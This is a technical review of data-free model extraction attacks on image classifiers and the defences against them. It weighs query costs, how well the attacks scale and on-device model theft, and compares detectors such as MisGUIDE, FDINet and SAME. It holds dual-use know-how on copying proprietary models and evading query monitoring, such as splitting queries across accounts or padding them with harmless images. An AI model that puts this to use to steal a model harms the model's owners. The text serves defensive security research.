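This result fits the finding that suitable images matter most. ImageNet contains many dogs, cats, birds, ships and trucks, so selecting images by class name gives a set similar to CIFAR-10. For a victim with unusual classes, there would be fewer suitable images to select.

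The E³ paper reports a much worse result for DFME than other groups do. In its run with the usual 20 million queries, DFME's clone reached only 40.61% accuracy against the 18-layer victim and 31.18% against a 34-layer one, which is where the claimed gain of over 50 percentage points comes from. The attacker received full probabilities, so the conditions were not unusually hard. Liu and colleagues and Miura and colleagues both got above 80% when they ran DFME themselves, so the run in the E³ paper probably went wrong. E³'s advantage in queries doesn't depend on that run, since even DFME's published 88.1% is lower than E³'s accuracy and takes 200 times as many queries.

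*Can't Steal?* describes another attack with surrogate photographs that costs less than training the target. The target is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers that other classifiers can use as input. Sha and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 without labels. With one training method, this took 20 hours on an A100 graphics processor and cost $58.68. Copying the encoder took 0.62 hours and cost $11.83, including $10 for queries. The saving is in computing rather than data, and neither total includes the cost of collecting images. At the same price per query, DFME's 20 million queries would cost $20,000.

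### Tuning, computing and time

The comparison assumes that the attacker succeeds on the first attempt. Truong and colleagues left tuning out of their query budgets, and each full tuning run of 20 million queries would add $20,000 at $1 per 1,000 queries. Attackers can avoid some of this cost by tuning on a victim model they train themselves, provided the settings also work on the real one.

Failed runs cost money too. Each run that Miura and colleagues abandoned after 10 million queries would have cost a paying attacker $10,000.

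It is also hard for an attacker to know when to stop querying. Nguyen and colleagues ran DisGUIDE, which they considered the best existing method, against a CIFAR-10 victim that returned hard labels. The clone's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. At $1 per 1,000 queries, stopping at the earlier point would have saved $1,400 but lowered the clone's accuracy by 23 percentage points. Both accuracies are also well below the 87.93% that Rosenthal and colleagues report after 8 million hard labels, so a buyer of 8 million queries can't count on reaching the published accuracy.

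A few hundred labelled test images would solve this problem. With 500, an attacker could easily tell a clone with 51% accuracy from one with 74%, and the labels would cost $20 at $0.04 each. An attacker with no images can't make this comparison, so having no data makes the attack more expensive even when the generator works.

Computing costs little compared with the queries. DisGUIDE took about 11 hours for 8 million queries. At the $2.934 per hour that Sha and colleagues quote for an A100, and assuming similar hardware, the computing would cost about $32, compared with $8,000 for the queries. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* reports that DFME took about five times as long to run as E³. IDEAL took about ten times as long, even with a nominal budget of only 250,000 queries, so an attack that saves queries may need more computing. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the savings usually exceed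 the cost of the extra computing.

Time can matter more than computing, because services may limit each customer's requests per second. At 10 images per second, 20 million queries take 23 days, and at 100 per second just over two days. The attacker can't prepare all the images in advance, since the generator learns from the answers to earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues add that providers monitor their systems for unusual use, so an attack with many queries is harder to hide.

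### When the victim runs on the attacker's own device

An attacker who has the classifier on a device pays none of these query prices, so Truong and colleagues call their attack a bigger threat to models on devices than to cloud services. If each answer took 20 milliseconds, one phone could answer 20 million queries in less than five days.

Apps that use machine learning often run the model on the phone. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, compared with 1,341 that used models on a remote server through the large cloud providers. Security tasks, such as face recognition and checking that the camera sees a live person, tended to run on the phone.

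But if the model is stored on the phone, an attacker may be able to copy the file. In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the developers had not encrypted the models, so an attacker could steal them just by unpacking the app. The attacker then has an exact copy of the victim model and doesn't need to query it or train a clone.

Encryption often didn't help, because an app has to decrypt a model before using it. Sun and colleagues installed apps on their own phone and used a standard tool to insert code into each app as it ran. The code detected when the app released a large block of memory, since a model stored there is complete and decrypted by then. They searched the block for typical contents of a model file, such as the names of network layers.

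Sun and colleagues report that this worked on 66% of the apps with protected models. They also report that the 18 different models they extracted served 347 apps, or 43% of those with protection, so the 66% may cover only the apps they ran. Together, the 347 apps and the 602 unprotected ones make up about 65% of all the apps with models on the phone. If the 66% applies to every protected app, that share rises to about 80%. They deliberately kept the method simple, so a skilled attacker would probably do better.

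Free queries therefore help the attacker mainly with the remaining 20% to 35% of apps. Even there, DFME needs precise probabilities for every class, while an app may show only that it has accepted an identity card. To read the probabilities, the attacker would have to look inside the running app, which is also how Sun and colleagues got the models out. Attacks that use only hard labels avoid this problem, but their copies are less accurate for the same number of queries.

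A device could in principle keep the model in a protected part of the processor that answers queries and never reveals the weights. Data-free extraction would then be a natural choice, because queries would be free and there would be no file to copy. But Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models on the phone used the graphics processor to speed them up, and that protected areas couldn't easily use the graphics processor. Their counts are from 2020, and better hardware or more careful developers may have made files harder to steal since.

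A thief might also prefer a clone to a stolen file because it is harder to trace. Sun and colleagues compared the digital fingerprints of model files to find models shared between apps, and found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence. A clone has different weights, so its fingerprint wouldn't match. But a thief who can extract the file has no reason to use DFME even to make a clone, because they can use the victim's weights to train it the way Micaelli and Storkey trained their student networks.

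## Whether the attack works beyond small benchmarks

Most results on data-free extraction come from SVHN and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Companies often sell classifiers that take larger images and sort them into hundreds of classes. Larger images and more classes make the attack harder for different reasons. A real attacker also has no test images for checking the clone.

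### Larger images

Classifiers trained on ImageNet usually take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The larger size matters most for MAZE and DFME, which estimate the victim's gradient from random changes to each image. One random direction is less informative in a larger image, because its average absolute cosine with the true gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. The average falls by a factor of seven, from 0.0144 for a CIFAR-10 image to 0.0021 for an ImageNet image.

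The guaranteed progress of a generator step depends on the square of the cosine, so it falls by a factor of 49. To match the quality of the gradient estimate that one direction gives on CIFAR-10, an attacker would need about 49 directions per image. With DFME's batches of 256 images, a round would then take 256 × (50 + 5) = 14,080 queries instead of 1,792, and only 9% of them would train the clone. DFME needed about 5,600 rounds to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that many rounds would take about 79 million queries at this rate.

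This estimate may be too high, because DFME did about as well with one direction as with ten, even though the cosine was four times smaller with one. It may also be too low, because a classifier of larger images is usually harder to copy. Measuring the gradient one value at a time would be impractical, since a single generator step with 256 images would take 38.5 million queries.

An attacker could avoid much of this problem by generating images of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them before sending them to the victim, so that the altered copies vary in only 3,072 values. But the enlarged images would have no fine detail, so the clone couldn't learn how the victim responds to it. Dual Student and DisGUIDE don't need this workaround because they use the clones' gradients, which are exact at any image size.

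Shi and colleagues tested several attacks on larger images, 256 by 256 pixels, with victims that classified four ten-class subsets of ImageNet. MAZE, DFME, DisGUIDE and two other earlier attacks reached 10% to 13% accuracy, close to guessing. The attacks had only 1,000 queries on one subset and between 30 and 130 on each of the others. Three of these four budgets are smaller than a single DFME batch, so the failures have little to do with image size.

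Their comparison on the ImageNet subset ImageNette is more informative. They gave the earlier attacks about 100 times as many queries as their own, though the exact budget is unclear because they also mention 500,000 queries. Their clone, trained on a diffusion model's pictures, was still 21.4% more accurate than the best earlier one. Their clones scored 64% to 70% depending on the victim, so if the 21.4% means percentage points, the best earlier attack reached between 42% and 49%. That is far above the 10% expected by chance, on images with 64 times as many values as CIFAR-10's. A generator that starts from random weights can apparently work at this image size, but telling apart ten classes as different as churches and parachutes is much easier than telling apart ImageNet's full 1,000.

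### More classes

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, so it shows the effect of the number of classes more clearly. Ten million queries provide a million answers per class on CIFAR-10 but only 100,000 on CIFAR-100, where a batch of 256 images averages fewer than three per class. Zhang and colleagues raised their batch size from 256 to 1,024 for CIFAR-100 to keep the images varied.

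Nguyen and colleagues ran DFME, DisGUIDE and their own attack, MetaDFME, on both datasets. DFME had 30 million soft labels, and the other two had 10 million hard labels each. The table gives the final accuracy of each clone, with normalized accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (victim 95.55%) | CIFAR-100 (victim 77.28%) |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 59.09% (0.62) | 24.26% (0.31) |
| DisGUIDE | 81.82% (0.86) | 50.21% (0.65) |
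| MetaDFME | 85.24% (0.89) | 56.42% (0.73) |

Every attack loses a larger share of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the clone and victim had the same 18-layer architecture on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10 an 18-layer clone copied a 34-layer victim. The attacks have improved, and DisGUIDE and MetaDFME both beat the 43.56% that Sanyal and colleagues reached from drawn shapes using the same number of hard labels. Neither beats the 72.83% that team reached from CIFAR-10 photographs. On CIFAR-100, real photographs have therefore helped more than any improvement in the generator.

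DFME's result on CIFAR-10 is 31 points below the 89.9% that Truong and colleagues published for the same number of queries. Part of the gap may come from the range of the pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the DisGUIDE experiments scale the victim's training images to between −1 and 1, the same range as the generator's output. They left out this scaling in all their runs because an attacker would rarely know the victim's exact input range. Their objection is fair for a service that accepts raw numbers, but a service that accepts ordinary image files converts them itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know the range.

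The comparison by Shi and colleagues also suggests that earlier attacks do poorly with many classes. On CIFAR-100, their clone reached 60.51% accuracy, at least 25 points more than the earlier attacks reached with 2 million queries, so those reached about 35% or less. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, their clone reached 45.97%, compared with about 22% for the best earlier attack and 64.55% for the victim. None of these experiments used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Nguyen and colleagues say they had no time to test on ImageNet.

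### Which version of the clone to keep

An attacker without test images can't tell when the clone is most accurate, which matters because its accuracy can swing widely. In the DisGUIDE run described earlier, the clone's accuracy was only 51.43% after 7.4 million queries.

Nguyen and colleagues measured these swings by testing each clone on real images after every 200 rounds. They divided the query budget into quarters and calculated the mean accuracy in each, with a 95% confidence interval.

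| Quarter of the budget | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-10 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-100 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.90 ± 3.48 | 54.39 ± 5.50 | 12.94 ± 1.71 | 21.76 ± 3.27 |
| Second | 61.20 ± 2.01 | 76.37 ± 0.46 | 27.39 ± 1.63 | 45.35 ± 0.63 |
| Third | 73.40 ± 0.80 | 81.52 ± 0.25 | 38.21 ± 0.63 | 53.46 ± 0.29 |
| Fourth | 80.94 ± 0.73 | 82.95 ± 0.35 | 46.47 ± 0.78 | 55.54 ± 0.18 |

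These intervals make the clones look steadier than they are. A confidence interval describes how precisely the tests determine the mean accuracy, but an attacker who stops at some point gets a single clone. At 256 queries per round, 10 million queries last about 39,000 rounds, which gives about 49 tests per quarter. If the researchers calculated the intervals in the usual way, the accuracy of single clones in the last quarter has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.2 for MetaDFME. Some of this spread comes from the steady rise in accuracy within the quarter rather than from fluctuations between clones.

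By this measure, MetaDFME halves the swings on CIFAR-10 late in the attack. Its advantage is larger earlier, so an attacker who has to stop halfway loses much less. The drop to 51.43% in the DisGUIDE run must be rare, because it is 22 points below the average for that quarter. An attacker might notice such a collapse by comparing the clone's answers with the victim's stored answers, which takes no new queries, but the researchers don't report trying this.

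### How MetaDFME steadies the clone

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the swings to shifts in the generated images. To reduce them, they use meta-learning, treating each round of the attack as a new task that the generator adapts to in a few steps.

The attacker keeps a base generator with parameters $\theta$. In every round, the attacker copies it and trains the copy for two small steps, using almost the same loss as DisGUIDE. The adapted copy, with parameters $\hat{\theta}$, makes the images for the victim to label. The attacker then moves the base generator towards the copy:

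$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat{\theta} - \theta)$$

If $\epsilon$ were 1, the base would become the copy, as in ordinary training. With a smaller $\epsilon$, the base moves only part of the way, so it changes slowly and keeps what the copies from many rounds have in common. Each new copy starts from this base, so its images should differ less from those of the previous round. Nguyen and colleagues took the update from Reptile, a meta-learning method, because it avoids the computationally expensive second derivatives that an exact solution would need.

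MetaDFME trains its clones much as DisGUIDE does, so the comparison between the two attacks is more direct than most. MetaDFME's final clone was 3.4 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, 6.2 on CIFAR-100 and 10.3 on MNIST, with almost no difference on SVHN. But the lead on CIFAR-10 depends on the number of adaptation steps per round. With one step instead of two, MetaDFME reached 81.00%, slightly less than DisGUIDE. With five, it reached 83.22% but took 6.5 hours instead of 4.4. Differences of two or three points are also about as large as the swings within a single attack. DisGUIDE takes one generator step per round, so some of MetaDFME's lead may come from the second step and not from the slowly moving base. Running DisGUIDE with two steps would test this.

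More queries don't always give a better clone, even with this remedy. On MNIST, MetaDFME's mean accuracy was 91.25% in the second quarter of the budget and 90.41% in the last quarter. An attacker who noticed this could have stopped halfway through the budget, but noticing it requires test images.

### Tuning without test images

Choosing the attack's settings runs into the same problem, because an attacker can't tell which of two clones is better. The attacker could tune on a victim model they trained themselves, but this works only if the best settings for that model are also best for the real target. DFME's query budgets don't include this tuning.

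Van Veen's experiments at Delft are a reason to doubt that the attack works beyond small benchmarks. He ran his search for the best MNIST settings three times, and each time a different combination came out best. The combination with the best average over the three searches was not the best in any single one.

The best optimizers also differed between datasets. On MNIST, the fastest run trained both networks with SGD and reached 95% accuracy in 4 epochs. The fastest run with DFME's usual pairing, SGD for the clone and Adam for the generator, took 6 epochs. On Fashion-MNIST, the usual pairing was clearly best.

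Fashion-MNIST was also much harder to tune for. With 125,000 queries, the best settings from the systematic search produced clones with 38% and 39% accuracy in two attempts, while randomly chosen settings reached 49% and 47%. When van Veen raised the budget to 3 million queries, the advantage of the tuned settings was less visible. Settings that work with a small budget may therefore not suit a large one, so an attacker can't rely on small trial runs to choose them. These were brief experiments on easy datasets, though.

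Differences between papers can be even larger. In van Veen's runs, DFME reached 95% on MNIST after 15,000 queries with good settings, but it reached 55.77% after 3 million in Nguyen and colleagues' runs. The two papers used different victim and clone architectures, and van Veen tuned for MNIST, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. Still, an attack with a good published result can fall far short in a new setting, even on the easiest dataset.

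### Attacks on a Microsoft Azure model

Three groups tested data-free attacks on the example digit classifier from a machine-learning tutorial on Microsoft Azure. Zhou and colleagues, who developed DaST, put the classifier online as a web service and attacked it without knowing its method or architecture. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *DST*, and Zhang and colleagues later attacked the same example model.

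All three groups wanted to fool the service with adversarial examples. They altered real MNIST test images step by step until the clone got them wrong, then sent the altered images to the service. The success rate is the share of altered images that the service misclassified, counting only those whose originals it had classified correctly. The table covers the version of the attack in which any wrong answer counts as a success.

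| Attack | Answers | Queries to train the clone | Success rate | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | soft | 20 million | 96.42% | 79.35% |
| DaST | hard | 20 million | 98.35% | 90.75% |
| DST | soft | 9 million | 95.02% | not reported |
| DST | hard | not stated | 96.44% | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | soft and hard | about 9,200 | 100% | 89.11% |

DST differs from DaST in the clone's structure and in the loss. Each block of the clone's network has a small gate that can skip the block, so the clone's depth adapts to the victim. The loss compares the two networks' outputs for each image as well as the distances between their outputs for different images in a batch. In the tests by Wang and colleagues on the Azure model, this loss raised the success rate from 70.28% to 83.24%, and the gates raised it to 95.02%. They report the same success rates under two methods of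 crafting adversarial examples, so it is unclear which method produced them.

Zhang and colleagues say they needed only 0.46% of DaST's queries. This is true if DaST needed 2 million, the point at which Zhou and colleagues saw the success rate of their soft-label version level off. Compared with the full 20 million, the share is 0.046%. One of the loss terms Zhang and colleagues use also takes extra queries, and they don't say whether their total of 9,200 includes them.

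The success rates measure how well adversarial examples transfer from clone to victim, not how accurately the clone classifies. DaST's soft-label clone was more than 12 points less accurate than the Azure model, which scored 91.93%, but its adversarial examples still fooled that model almost every time. When Shi and colleagues pretrained a clone on images from a diffusion model, its accuracy kept rising, while its success rate peaked within five epochs and then fell. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues gave DFME a large budget (4 million queries in their graph, 400 million in their text), and the clone's adversarial examples fooled the victim 97.8% of the time, although the clone was only 43.9% accurate.

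Success rates are also hard to compare across papers because, unlike a clone's accuracy, they depend on how much each group allows an image to change. On CIFAR-100, with soft labels and the same method of crafting adversarial examples, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 31% and 34% against two victims, while Zhang and colleagues report 94%.

The Azure model was also an easy target, and Zhou and colleagues call it too simple. Its inputs are grayscale digits with 784 values, about a quarter as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the test doesn't show that the attacks work on larger tasks. The model's accuracy is about what logistic regression reaches on MNIST. If it was a logistic regression, an attacker with precise probabilities could have copied it exactly with 785 queries, using the equations of Tramèr and colleagues.

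Zhou and colleagues also trained a network on the real MNIST images and used it to craft adversarial examples, without querying the service beforehand. These examples fooled the service 66.25% of the time, which means an attacker could get much of the success rate without extraction. The alterations were also large. In the hard-label attack, they were equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the DaST paper does not test how often random changes of that size would fool the model.

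The Azure tests show that a data-free attack can work through a web service when the attacker knows nothing about the model's design. But the target was a tutorial example that the researchers had put online themselves, not a protected commercial product.

### Other kinds of victim

The image classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, except for the Azure model, whose design the attackers didn't know. Data-free extraction uses only the victim's outputs, so it doesn't require a convolutional victim. But vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, may respond differently to the meaningless patterns that generators produce, which could change how many queries the attack needs.

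The attack needs changes when the victim isn't a single-image classifier. An object detector, for example, returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a score, and the number of boxes varies from image to image. The attacker therefore needs a rule for pairing the clone's boxes with the victim's before measuring their disagreement. A randomly initialized generator may also produce images in which the detector finds nothing, and the clone learns little from empty outputs.

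Graph neural networks process items and the links between them, such as the users of a social network and their connections. A link either exists or doesn't, so the tiny input changes that DFME uses to estimate gradients have no direct equivalent for links. Shen and colleagues (2021) developed two attacks on graph neural networks, and van Veen describes the results as "somewhat comparable" to those of attacks on image classifiers.

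## Whether a prediction service can block the attack

In the attacks described so far, the victim usually answers every query truthfully, but a prediction service can return less information, give false answers to suspicious queries, or cut off customers whose queries look like an attack. All these measures can also hurt honest customers, and Zhao and colleagues call the trade-off between usefulness and security a critical challenge for defences.

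### Returning only the class

The simplest defence is to return only hard labels. This doesn't change the service's accuracy, but it removes most of the information MAZE and DFME need to estimate the victim's gradient.

Suppose the victim gives an image the logits 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. The attacker moves the image by a step of 0.001 in a random direction. In that direction, the cat logit rises by 3 per unit and the dog logit falls by 1, so the cat logit becomes 2.003, the dog logit becomes 3.999, and the probability of cat rises from 11.73% to 11.77%. If the service returns probabilities (soft labels), the attacker divides this rise by the step and gets a slope of about 0.41. If it returns only the top class (hard labels), the attacker sees "dog" both times and gets a slope of zero. The label would change only after a step of 0.5, 500 times as long, because the gap of 2 between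 the cat and dog logits shrinks by 4 per unit.

The victim's contribution to the estimate is almost always zero, but it becomes far too large when the image lies so close to a decision boundary that the small step crosses it. The victim's answer then switches to another class, the loss may change by 2, and dividing by the step size of 0.001 gives a slope of 2,000.

*Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) presents ZSDB3KD, a method for building soft labels from hard ones. The method measures how far an image lies from the victim's decision boundaries. For example, an image of a dog close to the boundary with cat should get a fairly high probability for cat.

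To measure the distance, the attacker takes a second image from another class and searches along the line between the two for the point where the answer changes. Tiny changes at that point often flip the answer, so hard labels become informative again. The attacker tries 200 small random changes there and averages them, counting those that produce the other class as positive and the rest as negative. The average points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, toward the other class. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction and searches again, which gives a boundary point closer to the original image.

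The distances then become logits. Let $r_n$ be the image's distance to the boundary with class $n$, and let $S$ be the sum of $1/r_n$ over all the other classes. The logit is $1/(r_n S^2)$ for another class and $1/S$ for the image's own class. For a dog image at distance 1 from the cat boundary and 4 from the truck boundary, $S$ is 1.25 and the logits are 0.8 for dog, 0.64 for cat and 0.16 for truck. At Wang's temperature of 0.3, the probabilities are 59%, 34% and 7%.

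An attacker without data starts from random noise and moves each image away from the decision boundaries, assuming that training images lie farther from them than noise does. Wang made 8,000 CIFAR-10 images per class this way. The clone trained on them reached 59.46% accuracy, compared with 79.30% for the victim and 13.53% for a clone trained on plain noise with hard labels.

The usual estimate is that Wang's method needs about 4 billion queries, 200 times DFME's budget. Wang's settings make this plausible. If the limit of 5,000 queries applies to each of an image's nine distances, labelling the 80,000 images takes 3.6 billion queries, and making them takes additional queries.

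Later attacks need about 500 times fewer queries: DFMS-HL, DisGUIDE and CaBaGE each use about 8 million hard labels. DFMS-HL's clone was more than seven points more accurate than Wang's against a similar AlexNet, and the other two attacks came within about six points of their own soft-label results. Hard labels therefore greatly weaken gradient estimation but only slow down attacks that train the generator with the clones' gradients. Returning only hard labels also deprives honest customers of confidence scores, which they may need to pass doubtful cases to a person.

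### False answers to unusual images

A service can also mislead the attacker by answering some queries falsely. Generated images rarely look like the victim's training data, so a detector can pick them out, and the service can still answer everyone else truthfully. Shafran and colleagues' altered victim worked this way. *MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to defend specifically against data-free attacks.

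Their detector is a vision transformer that they fine-tuned on the victim's training images. It turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the owner calculates the mean and spread of these lists for every class. For each query, the service measures how far its list lies from the nearest class, relative to that class's spread. Beyond a threshold, the query counts as out-of-distribution, and the service returns a random answer with probability $p$. Gurve and colleagues chose $p = 0.7$. (Their printed algorithm compares $p$ with a normally distributed random number, which would make the actual share 76%.)

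They compared MisGUIDE with Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, who also worked on MAZE. Adaptive Misinformation alters the answer to every query that its detector flags as unusual. The table gives the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the service's accuracy for honest users in the last row.

| | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
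| DFME, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Honest users | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Both defences make the clones nearly useless, but Adaptive Misinformation also ruins the service by lowering its accuracy by 18 points. MisGUIDE lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, but this nearly doubles the share of wrong answers that honest users get, from 4.5% to 8.2%. If a random answer is right one time in ten, this loss means that the detector wrongly flags about 6% of ordinary test images.

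The detector, a fine-tuned vision transformer, is also a better classifier than the model it protects. It scored 98.10% on CIFAR-10 and 93.26% on CIFAR-100, compared with the victim's 77.52% on CIFAR-100. An owner who can run the detector on every query might do better to sell its predictions instead of the victim's.

### Wrong labels and wrong gradients

False answers damage the clone's training and the generator's training in different ways. In the clone's step, a false answer is a wrong target. With hard labels and $p = 0.7$, the service still returns a flagged image's true class 37% of the time, counting random answers that happen to be right, and each other class 7% of the time. The answers therefore still carry some information, and an attacker with many more queries might average out the noise, but 8 million queries were not enough for DisGUIDE.

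In the generator's step, DFME compares the answers to an image and its altered copy, and both answers have to be true. If the detector flags the two images, both answers are true for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs. In the earlier example with two pixels, the slope was 2.6. If the altered copy gets a false answer that raises the loss from 5 to 7, the slope becomes 2,000. Such errors are unrelated to the image and point the wrong way about as often as the right way. The effect should resemble that of Truong and colleagues' randomly reversed estimates, which made the attack fail.

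DisGUIDE never estimates the victim's gradient, so false answers can harm it only through the labels, but its clone's accuracy still fell from 94.2% to 24.3%. Wrong labels alone are enough to stop the attack, so an attacker can't get around this defence by giving up gradient estimation.

### Training a victim that is hard to copy

Detectors of unusual images help less if attackers can send natural ones. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, therefore give up on telling attackers from customers and replace the victim with a model that is harder to copy. They train the replacement $d$ against a simulated clone $f$:

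$$\min_{d}\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(V(x), d(x))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), d(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

The first term keeps $d$ close to the original victim on the training images $x$. The second term pushes $d$ towards answers that the clone fails to match on $\tilde{x}$, which are cropped, distorted, recoloured or grayscale versions of the same images. Cheng and colleagues train three such models with different architectures, and the service returns the average of their probabilities.

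MISLEADER was compared with several other defences, including MeCo (Zhenyi Wang et al., NeurIPS 2023). MeCo uses distributionally robust training, which prepares a model for the worst case among data distributions close to its training data. Three older defences, RandP, P-poison and GRAD, change the service's output probabilities. The attacks were DFME with 20 million soft labels and DFMS-HL with 8 million hard labels, both on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer clone. The figures are averages over five runs.

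| Defence | Clone, DFME | Clone, DFMS-HL | Honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 94.91% |
| RandP (random noise) | 84.28% | 84.02% | 93.98% |
| P-poison | 78.06% | 84.06% | 94.58% |
| GRAD | 79.33% | 84.28% | 94.65% |
| MeCo | 51.68% | 76.86% | 94.17% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 95.46% |

Honest users lose less than a point of accuracy with any of these defences, and MISLEADER makes the service slightly more accurate, probably because it averages three networks. The three older defences hardly affect the hard-label attack, presumably because they seldom change the most likely class.

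The DFME column overstates the protection. An attacker who receives probabilities can discard everything except the most likely class and run a hard-label attack such as DFMS-HL instead. This raises the clone's accuracy from 40.70% to 71.04% against MISLEADER, and from 51.68% to 76.86% against MeCo. DFMS-HL needs some starting images, but drawn shapes can be used. The protection is somewhat better on CIFAR-100, where MISLEADER lowered the DFMS-HL clone's accuracy from 72.57% to 55.82%.

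Random noise reduced the clone's accuracy by only three points, which is puzzling. Cheng and colleagues allowed the three older defences to change the probabilities by up to 1.0 in total, while DFME's gradient estimate depends on differences of about 0.00001, so noise anywhere near the limit should have made the estimate useless. Perhaps the noise was far below the limit on most queries, or similar images received similar noise, which would cancel in the difference.

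### Watching a customer's queries

A service can also look for customers who behave like attackers, without changing its answers. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares each query with typical training images of the class the victim predicts for it. For CIFAR-10, it keeps 100 such images per class and measures the query's distance to each one in five layers of the victim. A small network uses the resulting 500 distances to classify the query as normal or suspicious, and the service averages the verdicts over a batch of a customer's queries.

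With batches of 50 queries, this method detected DFME on CIFAR-10 every time and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest batches. DFME sends more than 50 queries in its first round, so the service could stop it almost at once. PRADA, an older detector, checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a normal distribution. It never detected DFME with batches of 50. With batches of 500, it flagged 30% of DFME's batches and 36% of the honest ones.

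Even a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per batch is a problem if one alarm is enough to block an account. A customer who sends 5,000 ordinary images submits 100 batches of 50, and if the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 82%. Yao and colleagues report no false alarms with batches of 500, so a cautious service could wait for a larger batch before blocking an account.

Queries that look natural are harder to catch. Thesia and Suthar found that PRADA lowered the success rate of DiMEx, their attack that uses a diffusion model, only from 84.9% to 61.2%. They propose a detector with two checks. The first compares the main model's answer with those of several small models trained on parts of the data, because the other models often disagree about an image near one model's decision boundary.

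The second check uses the order of the queries. DiMEx searches step by step, so its queries should move through the victim's feature space in a consistent direction. The service records each query's features $h_t$ in the victim's second-to-last layer, computes the displacement $h_t - h_{t-1}$ between consecutive queries, and averages the cosine between each displacement and the next. It raises an alarm if the average stays positive.

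Together, the checks cut the attack's success rate to 21.6%, compared with 55.4% for the first check alone and 41.2% for the second alone. Using both reduced accuracy for honest users by 1.4% and added about two milliseconds to each answer. Thesia and Suthar tested the checks only on CIFAR-10 and don't define the success rate, so it can't be compared with the clone accuracies above.

For honest traffic made up of unrelated images, the cosine between consecutive displacements should be about −0.5, not near zero as they expect, because the two displacements share an image and a jump to an unusual image tends to be followed by a jump back. This makes attacks easier to detect. But a customer who sends the frames of a video may also produce steady movement in one direction and look like an attacker.

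### Attacks from many accounts

An attacker can divide the queries among many accounts so that no single customer's history looks suspicious. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAME* that detectors relying on each user's history fail against this, and that a service should judge every query separately. Their defence trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, on the victim's training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. A second classifier labels the rebuilt image, and the query's suspicion score combines the rebuilding error with the difference between this classifier's answer and the victim's.

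The number of accounts doesn't affect this method, but judging single images causes more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that catches 95% of DFME's queries also flags 8% to 13% of honest images. Xie and colleagues suggest refusing suspicious queries or making the sender's computer solve a puzzle first, with harder puzzles for more suspicious images. Honest users are better off with a puzzle than a refusal, since they wait longer but still get a correct answer.

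FDINet falls between these two approaches because it needs a history of only 50 queries. To stay below that on every account, DFME would need more than 400,000 accounts for its 20 million queries. Yao and colleagues also tried to identify accounts that work together by testing whether their queries deviate from the training data in the same way. In a simulation of 100 customers, with up to 20 colluding, they classified more than 91% of pairs correctly. However, each account sent 50,000 queries, so the simulation doesn't show whether the method works when an attacker sends only a few queries from each account.

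Thesia and Suthar don't test their detector against several accounts. Splitting a search among them would break up the sequence that the second check depends on.

### Unusual customers and adapted attacks

The published results probably understate the harm to honest users. The experiments mostly represent honest users with test images from the same collection as the training data, but real customers send blurred photographs, screenshots and objects that the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. A detector of unusual images will flag some of these as attacks. Someone who sends a photograph of a deer at night may get a random answer from MisGUIDE and never learn that it was random.

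The detectors also work less well when the attacker queries with natural photographs. When SAME's threshold is set to catch 95% of the attacker's queries, it flags about 44% of honest images for KnockoffNets with CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 8% to 13% for DFME. FDINet caught 80% of KnockoffNets batches and all of DFME's. The main effect of these detectors may therefore be to push attackers who have no images towards public photographs or diffusion models.

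Researchers have seldom tested these defences against attacks adapted to them. Yao and colleagues ran two such tests on FDINet. In the first, an attacker who already had some of the victim's training images altered each query to make its features resemble those of real training images. FDINet still caught at least 99.7% of DFME's batches on all four datasets.

In the second test, the attacker mixed harmless images into the queries until the detector stopped raising alarms. For DFME on CIFAR-10, this took 163,709 extra images for every 50,000 attack queries, or 4.3 times as many queries in total. A budget of 20 million queries would grow to about 85 million, which would cost $85,000 at $1 per 1,000 queries. The extra images also have to resemble the victim model's ordinary inputs, and an attacker without data has few such images.

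Gurve and colleagues tested MisGUIDE against four attacks, some of which try to recover true answers from altered ones. The clones' accuracy stayed below 18%. All four attacks queried the victim with surrogate photographs, so the tests don't cover a data-free attacker who adapts the generator. Cheng and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.
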